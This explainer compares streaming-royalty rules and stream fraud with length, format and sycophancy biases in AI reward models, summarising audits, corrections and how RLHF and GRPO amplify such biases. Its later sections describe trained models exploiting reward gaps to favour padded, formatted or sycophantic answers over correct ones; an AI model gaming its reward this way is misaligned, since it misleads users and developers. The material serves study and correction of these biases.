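The Bulgarian trade group ANMIP surveyed 71 labels and artists in Southeast Europe, and 85% said that Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum had reduced their revenue, according to Music In Africa's *Spotify’s 1000-stream threshold criticised by Southeast European indie labels*. IMPALA's *Combating the Emergence of a Two Tier Industry* (2025), a report by independent labels, argues that such minimums and Deezer's bonuses for popular artists hurt classical, jazz and non-English music most. ANMIP and IMPALA both campaign against the policy, and the survey relies on respondents' own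 accounts of their income.

The newest payout figures are inconclusive. Infinite Catalog's *Louder & Clearer 2026* calculates from Spotify's data that $1.2 billion has shifted since 2022 to artists who earn more than $2 million a year. But that period begins before the minimum took effect, and the minimum moves far too little money to explain the shift.

### How a minimum can increase fake streams

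Spotify presented the minimum partly as a measure against fraud. Yu's model suggests that it may do nothing about fraud or even make it worse. Let $d_i$ be artist $i$'s share of all real streams, and let $t_i$ be the fake streams the artist buys, as a fraction of all real streams. Leaving out a constant, the artist's payoff is

$$u_i=\frac{d_i+t_i}{1+\sum_j t_j}\,V-t_i$$

The fraction is the artist's share of all streams, real and fake, and the final term is the cost of cheating. $V$ measures how well fraud pays:

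$$V=\frac{\lambda_0-\bar\lambda}{\xi\,\bar\lambda},\qquad \xi=\frac{\delta-\beta}{\beta}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the number of streams a fake account can produce without detection, and $\bar\lambda$ is the number an average real subscriber produces. A fake account costs $\delta$ subscription fees, and artists receive a fraction $\beta$ of each fee. If artists receive 70% of fees, and a fake account costs 1.1 fees and can produce 1.69 times as many streams as a real subscriber, $V$ is about 1.2.

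Suppose a service has one star with 90% of the real streams and ten small artists with 1% each. With $V=1.2$, the star has no reason to buy fake streams, because they would mostly dilute the star's own real ones. Each small artist buys fake streams until their real and fake streams together equal about 2.7% of all real streams, after which another fake stream would cost more than it earned. Together, the ten artists buy fake streams equal to about 17% of all real streams.

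A minimum of 2.5% would change nothing, since every cheater is already above it. But if the service sets the minimum at 3%, a small artist who stays at 2.7% earns nothing. So every small artist buys enough fake streams to reach 3%, and fake streams rise to 20% of the real total. The star's share of all streams falls from about 77% to 75%. The small artists also lose money, because the extra fake streams cost more than they bring in.

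This result holds for minimums slightly above the level that cheaters would choose anyway. Yu does not work out the effect of a much higher minimum, which would also cut off honest artists with small audiences. The model treats each track as a separate artist. In practice, someone with thousands of tracks may spread bot streams thinly to avoid notice. The minimum forces them to put at least 1,000 streams on each track they want to earn from, which could make fraud easier to detect.

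### Charging for artificial streams

Spotify's third change makes fraud more expensive. HITS Daily Double's *Spotify Locks In New Royalty Rules* reports that from 2024 the company would charge labels and distributors for each of their tracks on which it detects "flagrant" artificial streaming. The charge also gives distributors a reason to check whose music they accept.

In Yu's model, raising the cost of a fake account works better than setting a minimum. Fraud stops when $V$ is no more than $1/(1-d_{\min})$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest artist's share of real streams. In the example this limit is 1.01, and $V$ falls below it when the cost of a fake account rises from 1.1 to 1.18 subscription fees. So a charge that added 8% of a subscription fee to the expected cost of each fake account would be enough. But Spotify can only charge for fraud it detects, and a large charge that cheaters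 rarely face may deter them less than a small one they expect. There are no known figures for how much artificial streaming the charges have prevented.

### Deezer's artist-centric payments

Deezer introduced what it calls artist-centric payment in 2023, in partnership with Universal. The service still divides a common pool, but some streams now count for more than others. Deezer removes noise and doubles the weight of streams for artists who have more than 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. According to Jensen (2024), in *Rethinking Music Streaming Royalties*, it also doubles the weight of streams that did not come from an algorithmic recommendation. It counts no more than 1,000 streams from any one user.

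The cap limits what an artist can earn from overnight streaming. Deezer removes silent tracks, but a fan could loop a quiet 31-second song. If the cap applies each month and the other weights stay equal, the artist would receive about $15 a month from that fan, compared with $406 without a cap. That is still more than the $10 subscription, so someone could profit from a fake account that escaped detection. With an average of 480 streams per subscriber, the cap would have to be below about 690 streams to remove that profit.

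Jensen reports that Deezer expected its changes to redistribute only 1% to 2% of revenue. Moreau and colleagues tested a version of the system on a year of listening by 154,505 users, about 890 million streams. They found that it would not significantly improve the pay of professional artists, although it was meant to.

Paying twice as much for some streams as for others changes most artists' income less than it changes the rate per stream, because most artists have both kinds. Gierens (2026), in *Weighted Pro-Rata*, estimates that editorial and algorithmic playlists now supply 40% of Spotify's streams, and proposes paying less for these than for music that listeners actively choose. If playlist streams count for half as much, each chosen stream earns 25% more. Yet an artist with the average 60% of chosen streams gains nothing, and one with 70% gains only about 6%. Gierens's headline figure,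 an increase of up to 67% per chosen stream, matches the case where playlist streams earn nothing.

### SoundCloud and user-centric payment

SoundCloud, a service popular with independent musicians, went further in 2021 and introduced user-centric payment under the name Fan Powered Royalties, which MIDiA Research's *Changing streaming’s royalty model will unlock a new music economy* describes. Under this rule, the sleeping fan would be worth at most $7 to Vulfpeck. A fan who also plays other artists by day can still shift nearly all of the $7 to one band by leaving its album on overnight. Sönke Albers, in Kühne Logistics University's *Is music streaming fairly compensated?*, concludes that streaming all night can't affect user-centric payment, but that is true only of the total each fan pays.

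Two simulations estimate what would happen if a large service adopted this system. Meyn, Kandziora and Albers, working with Michel Clement, combined a German survey of 3,326 people with Spotify data and found that the system would redistribute nearly €170 million a year. Universität Hamburg's *A win for hip hop, a bust for classical music* (2022) reports that hip-hop would lose the most, because it gains €109 million a year from pro rata payment, while rock loses €66 million and classical music €30 million. Moreau and colleagues found that hip-hop would also lose in France, along with superstars, new releases and the least popular artists. If new releases earned less, artists would have slightly less reason to put out music constantly.

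Clement attributes part of hip-hop's advantage to its short songs. User-centric payment would reduce that part but not remove it, because each subscriber's fee would still be divided according to streams. Most of the change comes from heavy listeners, who currently direct more money than they pay in. The two studies agree on hip-hop, which is reassuring because earlier studies often conflicted. CNM's *Music streaming* (2021), a French report, attributes those conflicts to differences in methods, data and periods.

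Both simulations hold people's listening fixed and recalculate who gets the money, so they can't show whether artists would write different songs. Jensen and Wikström (2025), in *Expectation Meets Reality*, used the same approach to compare five alternatives for 160,000 users. They found that systems with a clear principle, such as sending each subscriber's fee to the artists they play, generally met their goals better than systems designed to favour a particular group of artists.

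### Whether songs changed afterwards

No known study has examined whether songs became longer or started differently after any of these corrections. Research from 2026 added new models and payout figures, but no measurements of the songs. SoundCloud's switch would be hard to study, because artists usually release the same recording on every service and most of the others still pay pro rata.

Spotify's changes also give little reason to expect ordinary songs to change in length. Hits easily clear the minimum, and the reward for shortening them is the same as before. So if pop songs have stayed the same length since 2024, that is not evidence against the payment rule's influence.

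The rule for noise changed substantially on a known date, and music can serve as a comparison group. If uploaders chose 31 seconds because of the payment threshold, new noise tracks should have clustered at that length until early 2024 and just above two minutes afterwards, with no such shift among songs. Researchers would need only the length and release date of each track, which Spotify displays. They should also count how many short rain recordings disappeared and how many came back with a little music added.

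## Finding length and format preferences in a reward model

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours long answers can make an answer longer, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the two scores. Nobody can run this experiment on hit songs. To test the reward model systematically, the developer needs an audit set, which is a fixed collection of test answers.

### Scoring matched pairs

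One way to test for a length preference is to take a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and write a longer version of each that adds no content. The reward model then scores all four answers. The scores below are invented and cover four questions.

| Question | Short, correct | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
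| 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Lengthening the correct answers raises their scores by 0.75 points on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size means the reward model predicts that a judge will pick the longer answer 68% of the time. This bonus can lift a wrong answer above a correct one. When both answers are short, the correct one scores higher on three of the four questions. That falls to two when only the wrong answer is long, and rises to four when only the correct answer is long.

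The average score gap and the share of wrong answers that win are both worth reporting, because a win rate alone can mislead. In a matched pair, no other difference offsets the feature under test, so even a bonus of a hundredth of a point could win nearly every time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers about why leaves change colour. One is long, has bold type and invents an "autumn hormone", and the other is plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored them −3.0312 and −3.0468. The wrong answer wins, but the gap is so small that the formula gives it a 50.4% chance of being preferred.

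A real test needs many more than four questions. With 200 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so anything from 43% to 57% could be chance. The test also needs several reward models. Their scores are on different scales, so *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) divides each gap by the spread of the scores before comparing models.

The hardest part is to change only one feature. Testers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to tidy up other things as well. In one of Reber and colleagues' checks, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, fixed the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing those two versions would conclude that an opening vowel costs two points. The remedy is to rewrite twice. For a short answer $y$, the effect of length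 is

$$\delta=r\big(x,\text{long}(y)\big)-r\big(x,\text{short}(\text{long}(y))\big)$$

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so the effects of its typo corrections cancel out. In the film review, the second rewrite restored the vowel and the score stayed at −5.6, so the method correctly estimates that the vowel has no effect. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. This assumption is doubtful for length, because a model that lengthens an answer may also add facts.

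### Why a correlation is not enough

It is quicker to score a large collection of existing answers and see whether the long ones score higher. But the relationship between score $r$ and length $n$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,n)=\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r,n\mid x)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb E[r\mid x],\,\mathbb E[n\mid x]\big)$$

The last term compares different prompts. A request for an essay draws longer answers than a request for a capital city, and those answers may also score higher on average. This difference between prompts doesn't affect which answer wins, because competing answers respond to the same prompt. Average song length on a chart can mislead in the same way, since it can fall when hip-hop replaces pop even if no artist has shortened a song.

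The other term compares answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what the developer wants to know. However, the longer answers may also be more accurate or thorough, in which case a reward model that ignored length would still score them higher. Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models of 2024 and found much larger effects of length with simple averages than with double rewriting. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of using simple averages.

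If rewriting is impractical, a regression can at least estimate what would happen at equal length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does this in a study of social bias:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{len}}$$

$P$ is the probability that the reward model prefers the first answer, and $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is how many more tokens the first answer has than the second. On a set of ethical comparisons, every model preferred the longer text, with a length coefficient $\beta_1$ between 0.07 and 0.14. At 0.1, ten extra tokens would raise the probability of preferring an answer from 50% to 73%. But accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of the unadjusted figure, so length explained almost none of the models' accuracy.

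### Long and short answers to the same maths problem

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, where a correct answer stays correct at any length. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one wrong answer to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then told the same model to make the correct answer much wordier, and the new versions averaged 477 words. Each reward model compared the wrong answer with both versions of the correct one. If length made no difference, the correct answer would win equally often in both comparisons.

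| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Gap (points) | Gap after the correction below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

Only DeBERTa, a model from 2023, prefers longer answers. It does no better than guessing when the answers are of similar length, so its 84% score reflects that preference rather than skill at maths. The four newer models prefer shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, picks the correct answer over the wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer is short, but only 56% of the time when it is long.

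Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the study includes no versions of these models from before the curation. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline and still differ in how much they penalise length, so the language model each is built on must matter too.

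The test also lacks a long wrong answer, which makes it hard to tell whether the reward model penalizes length or this particular rewriting. If the small model introduced mistakes as it padded the answers, the lower scores would be justified. Most people would also probably rather read 171 words than 477. Fein and colleagues require only that verbosity not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, not that length have no effect on scores.

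The same study shows that a correlation between length and reward can mislead. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, longer answers tended to score higher with all five models. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four models that penalised verbosity in the maths test. A developer who relied on those figures might add a length penalty to AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already penalises long answers too heavily.

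### Removing the length direction

A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$, and then combines them into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over the long correct answers and over the short ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a "probe" $\mathbf p$ that points in the direction associated with verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer before scoring it:

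$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

This correction needs no retraining. It closed most of the gap in four of the models, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's success rate with long correct answers fell from 84% to 47%. A successful correction should have this effect on a model that can't judge the maths, because removing a bias doesn't give the model that ability.

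Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with AllenAI-Llama-8B losing 1.9 points. The researchers consider any loss clearly below five points acceptable. That threshold is generous, because about five points separate the best model on that leaderboard from the fifth.

The benefit was also small when the reward models chose among ordinary answers. Given 64 attempts at each maths problem, they picked a correct one 62.1% of the time before the correction and 62.8% after it. The whole improvement came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Even before the correction, the newer models' scores had almost no relationship with length among those 64 attempts. A bias that is clear when comparing answers of 171 and 477 words may hardly matter when the candidates are all of similar length.

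The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging. Before the change, correct answers that began by admitting uncertainty won about 23 percentage points less often on average, and removing the direction for hedging almost eliminated the difference. The technique worked less well on the tendency to agree with the user, because removing that direction often made the reward models reject users' correct suggestions too. Fein and colleagues conclude that some biases lie mostly along one direction, while others are entangled with how the model scores quality.

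### Lists, bold type, emoji and exclamation marks

Format is easier to test than length, because a tester can delete the bold type from an answer without changing its words. For each format feature, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that feature. The results are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier, but they show how much reward models can differ. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

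| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 |

Nearly all the models tested favoured bold type, but they disagreed about emoji. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, though not format bias. It has a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX and a stronger preference for lists.

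Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate as the target, but readers may have good reasons to like a list, and a higher rate is evidence of bias only if readers don't share the preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore asked people to judge the same matched pairs as the reward models. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with most people in only about 15% of pairs, because people mostly preferred the lists too. The models preferred padded answers only 60.1% of the time, yet they disagreed with people more often about length.

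More recent tests measure whether reward models favor style over correctness. RM-Bench includes each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the correct answer has a richer style than the wrong one in easy pairs, the same style in normal pairs, and a plainer style in hard pairs. Shinoda and colleagues report that FsfairX was right on 88% of easy pairs but only 50% of hard ones. A 70-billion-parameter model, the best on the original RewardBench at the end of 2025, was more accurate overall, but the gap between its easy and hard scores was no smaller (93% and 52%).

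Rewritten pairs of answers can reveal a bias that doesn't show up in naturally occurring pairs. Another model in that study, GRM, scored almost the same on RewardBench whether the better answer was longer (89.9%) or shorter (89.3%). On RM-Bench, it scored 87% when the better answer was longer and 46% when it was shorter. Part of the difference may be due to formatting, which RM-Bench varies along with length.

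*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. In each pair, the voter preferred the shorter answer, and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with the voters only 20% to 51% of the time. Some of these votes were probably careless, and choosing only cases where the shorter answer won would pick out many of the careless ones. But random votes would pull agreement towards 50%, so they can't explain a figure of 20%.

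One of the five was a Skywork model from the same series as three of those that penalised verbosity in maths. It agreed with the voters on 23% of these pairs. A reward model can evidently give lower scores to padded maths solutions and still give higher scores to long, formatted answers in conversation, so a developer should test it on the kinds of prompts it will score.

All these tests require someone to name a feature in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and checks them on altered answers. From 50 pairs, it identified six suspect preferences in one model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

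### How the preferences get into the data

Judges tend to choose longer answers. In Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the difference was 36%. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, but people did not.

The two collections contain different answers, so differences between them can't be attributed solely to whether the judge was human or AI. In a third collection, UltraFeedback, GPT-4's preferred answers were only 13% longer. GPT-4 had rated qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and the researchers then combined the ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings made GPT-4 focus less on form. The judge's instructions may therefore matter as much as whether the judge is human.

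Training can also exaggerate a preference. In 2,500 examples from the data used to train their four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time in matched pairs, where the list was the only difference. Part of this gap is to be expected, because content also influenced the annotators' choices. But across five features, including length and jargon, the models tended to choose the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people judging the same pairs, if anything, slightly preferred the answer with less (−0.12).

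Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing a list from a training set of 71,600 pairs, and the resulting reward model was neutral, choosing lists 51% of the time. They then added about 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the data, in which the answer with a list always won, and the rate rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of examples favoring bold type raised the rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with both features at once and found preferences of 89% for bold type and 92.5% for lists. A few examples are probably enough because nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them.

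Ordinary preference data is harder to clean because thorough answers tend to be long, and long answers are more likely to have headings and lists. Annotators who care only about thoroughness will therefore appear to reward length, headings and lists too.

### Whether length is a spurious cue

Much of the research on length bias treats length as a spurious cue that accompanies good answers without making them better. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object that longer answers usually contain more information, which readers want. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which tends to grow with length.

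As a test, GPT-4 judged altered versions of its own answers against the originals. An answer lost more often than it won when it was pasted three times or filled with broad, unrelated detail. More comprehensive answers beat the originals, and concise ones lost to them. Ten reward models also scored the comprehensive answers highest (4.09 on average), followed by the originals (3.23) and the concise ones (1.16). Human judges preferred the comprehensive answer to the original 62% of the time, and the concise answer to the original only 11% of the time.

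So reward models don't simply score answers by word count, and at least some of what they reward in long answers is what people want. But the measure of information mass is weak evidence for the theory, because Hu and colleagues use conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is and is a poor guide to whether a reader needs it. In one of their examples, where the question was whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer with more than 500 words of reasoning, while people preferred a short one.

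Lamparth and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature helps explain why the two sides disagree. A feature is spurious if it tells you nothing more about the true reward once you know the prompt and the other features on your list. Length may be spurious if the list includes the number of relevant facts in the answer, but otherwise it carries real information because it stands in for that number. Whether a feature counts as spurious can also depend on the audit set and on who supplies the judgements.

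Comparing answers of equal length can't settle the dispute, because matching the lengths removes the value of extra information along with any reward for padding. When Hu and colleagues compared the comprehensive answers with others of similar length, people preferred the comprehensive ones 56% of the time instead of 62%, so about half of their lead over an even split had depended on being longer.

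A better test would use three versions of each answer: a short one, one padded to twice the length, and one expanded to the same length with relevant facts. If the padded version scores higher than the short one, the reward model is rewarding length itself. Any amount by which the informative version outscores the padded one is a reward for content. Human votes on the same three versions would show how much of that content readers wanted.

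Existing studies cover parts of this test. DeBERTa's results in maths are strong evidence that it rewards padding, and the ten reward models' preference for comprehensive answers is consistent with rewarding information. The newer models in the maths test penalised padding, so the usual complaint about length bias no longer applies to them on that kind of question. We don't know whether they also penalise useful detail, because the maths test had no version with additional relevant facts.

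## How training turns a preference in the reward into a change in the output

If a reward model scores one answer 0.2 points above another, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that judges will pick it 55% of the time. A policy trained on those scores can end up giving that answer almost every time, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest and only the KL penalty limits how far it moves.

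### From a small gap to large odds

The best policy under the training objective gives each response its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to one. Take two equally good answers to a prompt, one in plain paragraphs and one with a bulleted list, and suppose the starting model writes each equally often. If the list scores 0.2 points higher, the best policy has

$$\frac{\pi^\star(\text{list})}{\pi^\star(\text{plain})}=e^{0.2/\beta}$$

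| β | Odds of a list | Share of answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.04 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

With β at 1, the policy writes lists as often as the reward model predicts judges will prefer them. A smaller β raises the judges' odds to the power $1/\beta$, so at 0.02, odds of 1.2 to 1 become $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100 to 1.

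The KL penalty has little effect here because the starting model already writes lists half the time. A policy that always wrote lists would have a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so at β = 0.02 the penalty would be 0.014 points, while the average score would rise by 0.1 points. The penalty limits rare behaviour more effectively. If the starting model used a list only once in a thousand answers, the best policy would use lists in less than 1% of answers at β = 0.1, but in 96% at β = 0.02.

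Even a tiny difference in reward can affect the output. In the earlier example about autumn leaves, the wrong answer scored only 0.0156 points higher than the correct one. If the starting model gave both equally often, the best policy at β = 0.02 would give the wrong one 69% of the time.

The effect of a 0.2-point gap also depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two developers who both use β = 0.02 may therefore change their policies by very different amounts if one reward model's scores are more spread out than the other's.

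Pay per stream has no such exponential. If a small artist's song draws 10% more streams than another song, it earns about 10% more, and the payment formula doesn't remove the other song from the catalogue.

### When answers differ in content too

Real answers with lists also differ from those without them in what they contain. In that case the average gap determines which way the policy first moves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. If a habit appears in a fraction $q$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt, a weak push from the reward changes that fraction by about

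$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\beta}\left(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of answers with or without the habit. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

When training pushes strongly toward higher reward, a developer who checks only average scores can wrongly predict which kind of answer will become more common. Suppose half the starting model's answers are plain and all score 1.0. The other half have lists, and half of those score 1.3 while the rest score 0.5. Answers with lists average only 0.9, so a weak push makes them rarer. But at β = 0.1, the exponential makes the best-scoring lists so probable that the optimal policy uses a list about 91% of the time.

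### Why training stops short of the optimum

These odds describe the best possible policy, but a real training run ends well before reaching it. The policy learns from comparisons between the answers it generates. Once nearly all of them contain lists, it seldom generates one without a list to compare them with, so learning slows.

A simplified model with only two answers shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability of the list and $z$ the logarithm of its odds, which starts at zero. If each training step follows the slope of the objective, then

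$$\text{change in } z \text{ per step}=\eta\,p(1-p)\,(0.2-\beta z)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The last bracket reaches zero at the optimum, where $z=0.2/\beta$. But $p(1-p)$ also shrinks as the list takes over. With $\eta=1$, training for 600 steps reaches the optimum of 7.4 to 1 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.02, the odds after 600 steps are only about 70 to 1, and it would take more than 400,000 steps to get halfway to 22,000.

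The step size in this example is arbitrary, but Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02 and 600 steps in the language model experiment that comes up again in the discussion of checking corrections. Stopping early gives little protection either, because at odds of 70 to 1 the policy still uses a list in more than 98% of its answers.

Some behaviour may never come up in training. If the starting model would give a certain answer once in a million tries and the run samples 100,000 answers, that answer will probably never appear, so its score can't affect the model.

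Training can also settle on a policy other than the optimal one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal policy would keep the starting model's variety and drop only the invalid answers, but a real model may be unable to represent that policy exactly. With a small β, a slight advantage in validity then outweighs a large loss of variety. A language model can also easily learn to repeat one valid answer, so training tends to produce fewer and fewer different answers. This qualitative prediction implies that a habit could spread partly because the policy has become repetitive.

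### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, produced the best-known early evidence that preference training rewards length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD consists of conversations for which a language model wrote both a helpful and a deliberately unhelpful reply. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm, with β = 0.04.

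A policy can raise its score by writing longer answers or by writing better ones of the same length. To separate these effects, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. The earlier split of song length by genre worked the same way.

| Preferences | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Rise in score | Share of the rise at equal length |
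|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

In WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in score came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers before training were as long as those after it, which leaves little to compare. A second run with β = 0.12 kept the lengths closer together, but only 15% of the improvement remained when comparing answers of equal length. The Stack result may understate the effect of length, since those answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

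The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. The policies trained only for length won 56%, 59% and 64% of the comparisons, while those trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 prompts in each setting, differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

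The WebGPT policy trained only for length won nearly as often as the policy trained with the reward model, though its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. A preference for long answers among the judges doesn't explain these results, so training for length must have improved the answers in some other way.

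Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty led the policy to add description instead of repetition, because repetition would have taken it far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the WebGPT policy wrote 167 tokens and won only 53% of comparisons. This fits the view that longer answers often contain information readers want. It also makes the experiment better evidence of how little the reward models added than of how much readers value length.

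Raising the KL penalty from β = 0.04 to 0.12 should reduce the effect of a 0.2-point reward gap from a factor of 148 to a factor of about 5. Answers shortened from 230 tokens to 120 in WebGPT, but only from 257 to 250 in Stack, and they grew slightly in RLCD. The more restricted policies also lost to the standard ones in all three settings, winning 43% to 45% of comparisons. A stronger KL penalty weakens the useful effects of the reward along with the harmful ones.

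The reward models in this study are from 2023. Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalise verbosity in maths, and with those models the same exponential would favour answers that are too short.

### When the training formula favours length

Answers can grow longer during training even when the reward doesn't depend on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, wrote longer responses as training went on. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth may come from the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

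GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It then measures how far each score is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This quantity is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But GRPO also divides by the number of tokens in the answer, $n_i$, so answer $i$ changes the policy by an amount proportional to

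$$\frac{A_i}{n_i}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction of change that would make the answer more likely. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, which each get a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, which each get 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token in GRPO | Weight when dividing by a fixed 1,000 |
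|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

GRPO discourages the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly as the short wrong one, although both earned the same reward. Among correct answers, it encourages the short one more. The formula therefore favours shorter answers when the policy is right and longer ones when it is wrong. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, the push toward longer answers should dominate.

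To remove this bias, Liu and colleagues divided by a constant instead of the answer's length. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both versions while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed, but the corrected version prevented this runaway growth. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with the corrected version also gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its reasoning was about as good.

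So some of the extra length accompanied better reasoning, and some came from the formula. The experiment doesn't show the exact proportions, because the corrected version also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But that second change treats long and short answers the same, so it is less likely to be the reason that wrong answers in particular got shorter.

Other evidence also supports this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method and finds that the policy writes longer answers when it trains on wrong answers as well as correct ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to grade-school maths problems had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. This second result is weak support, because it covers only 100 problems and the correct answers did not get shorter, although the formula suggests they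 would.

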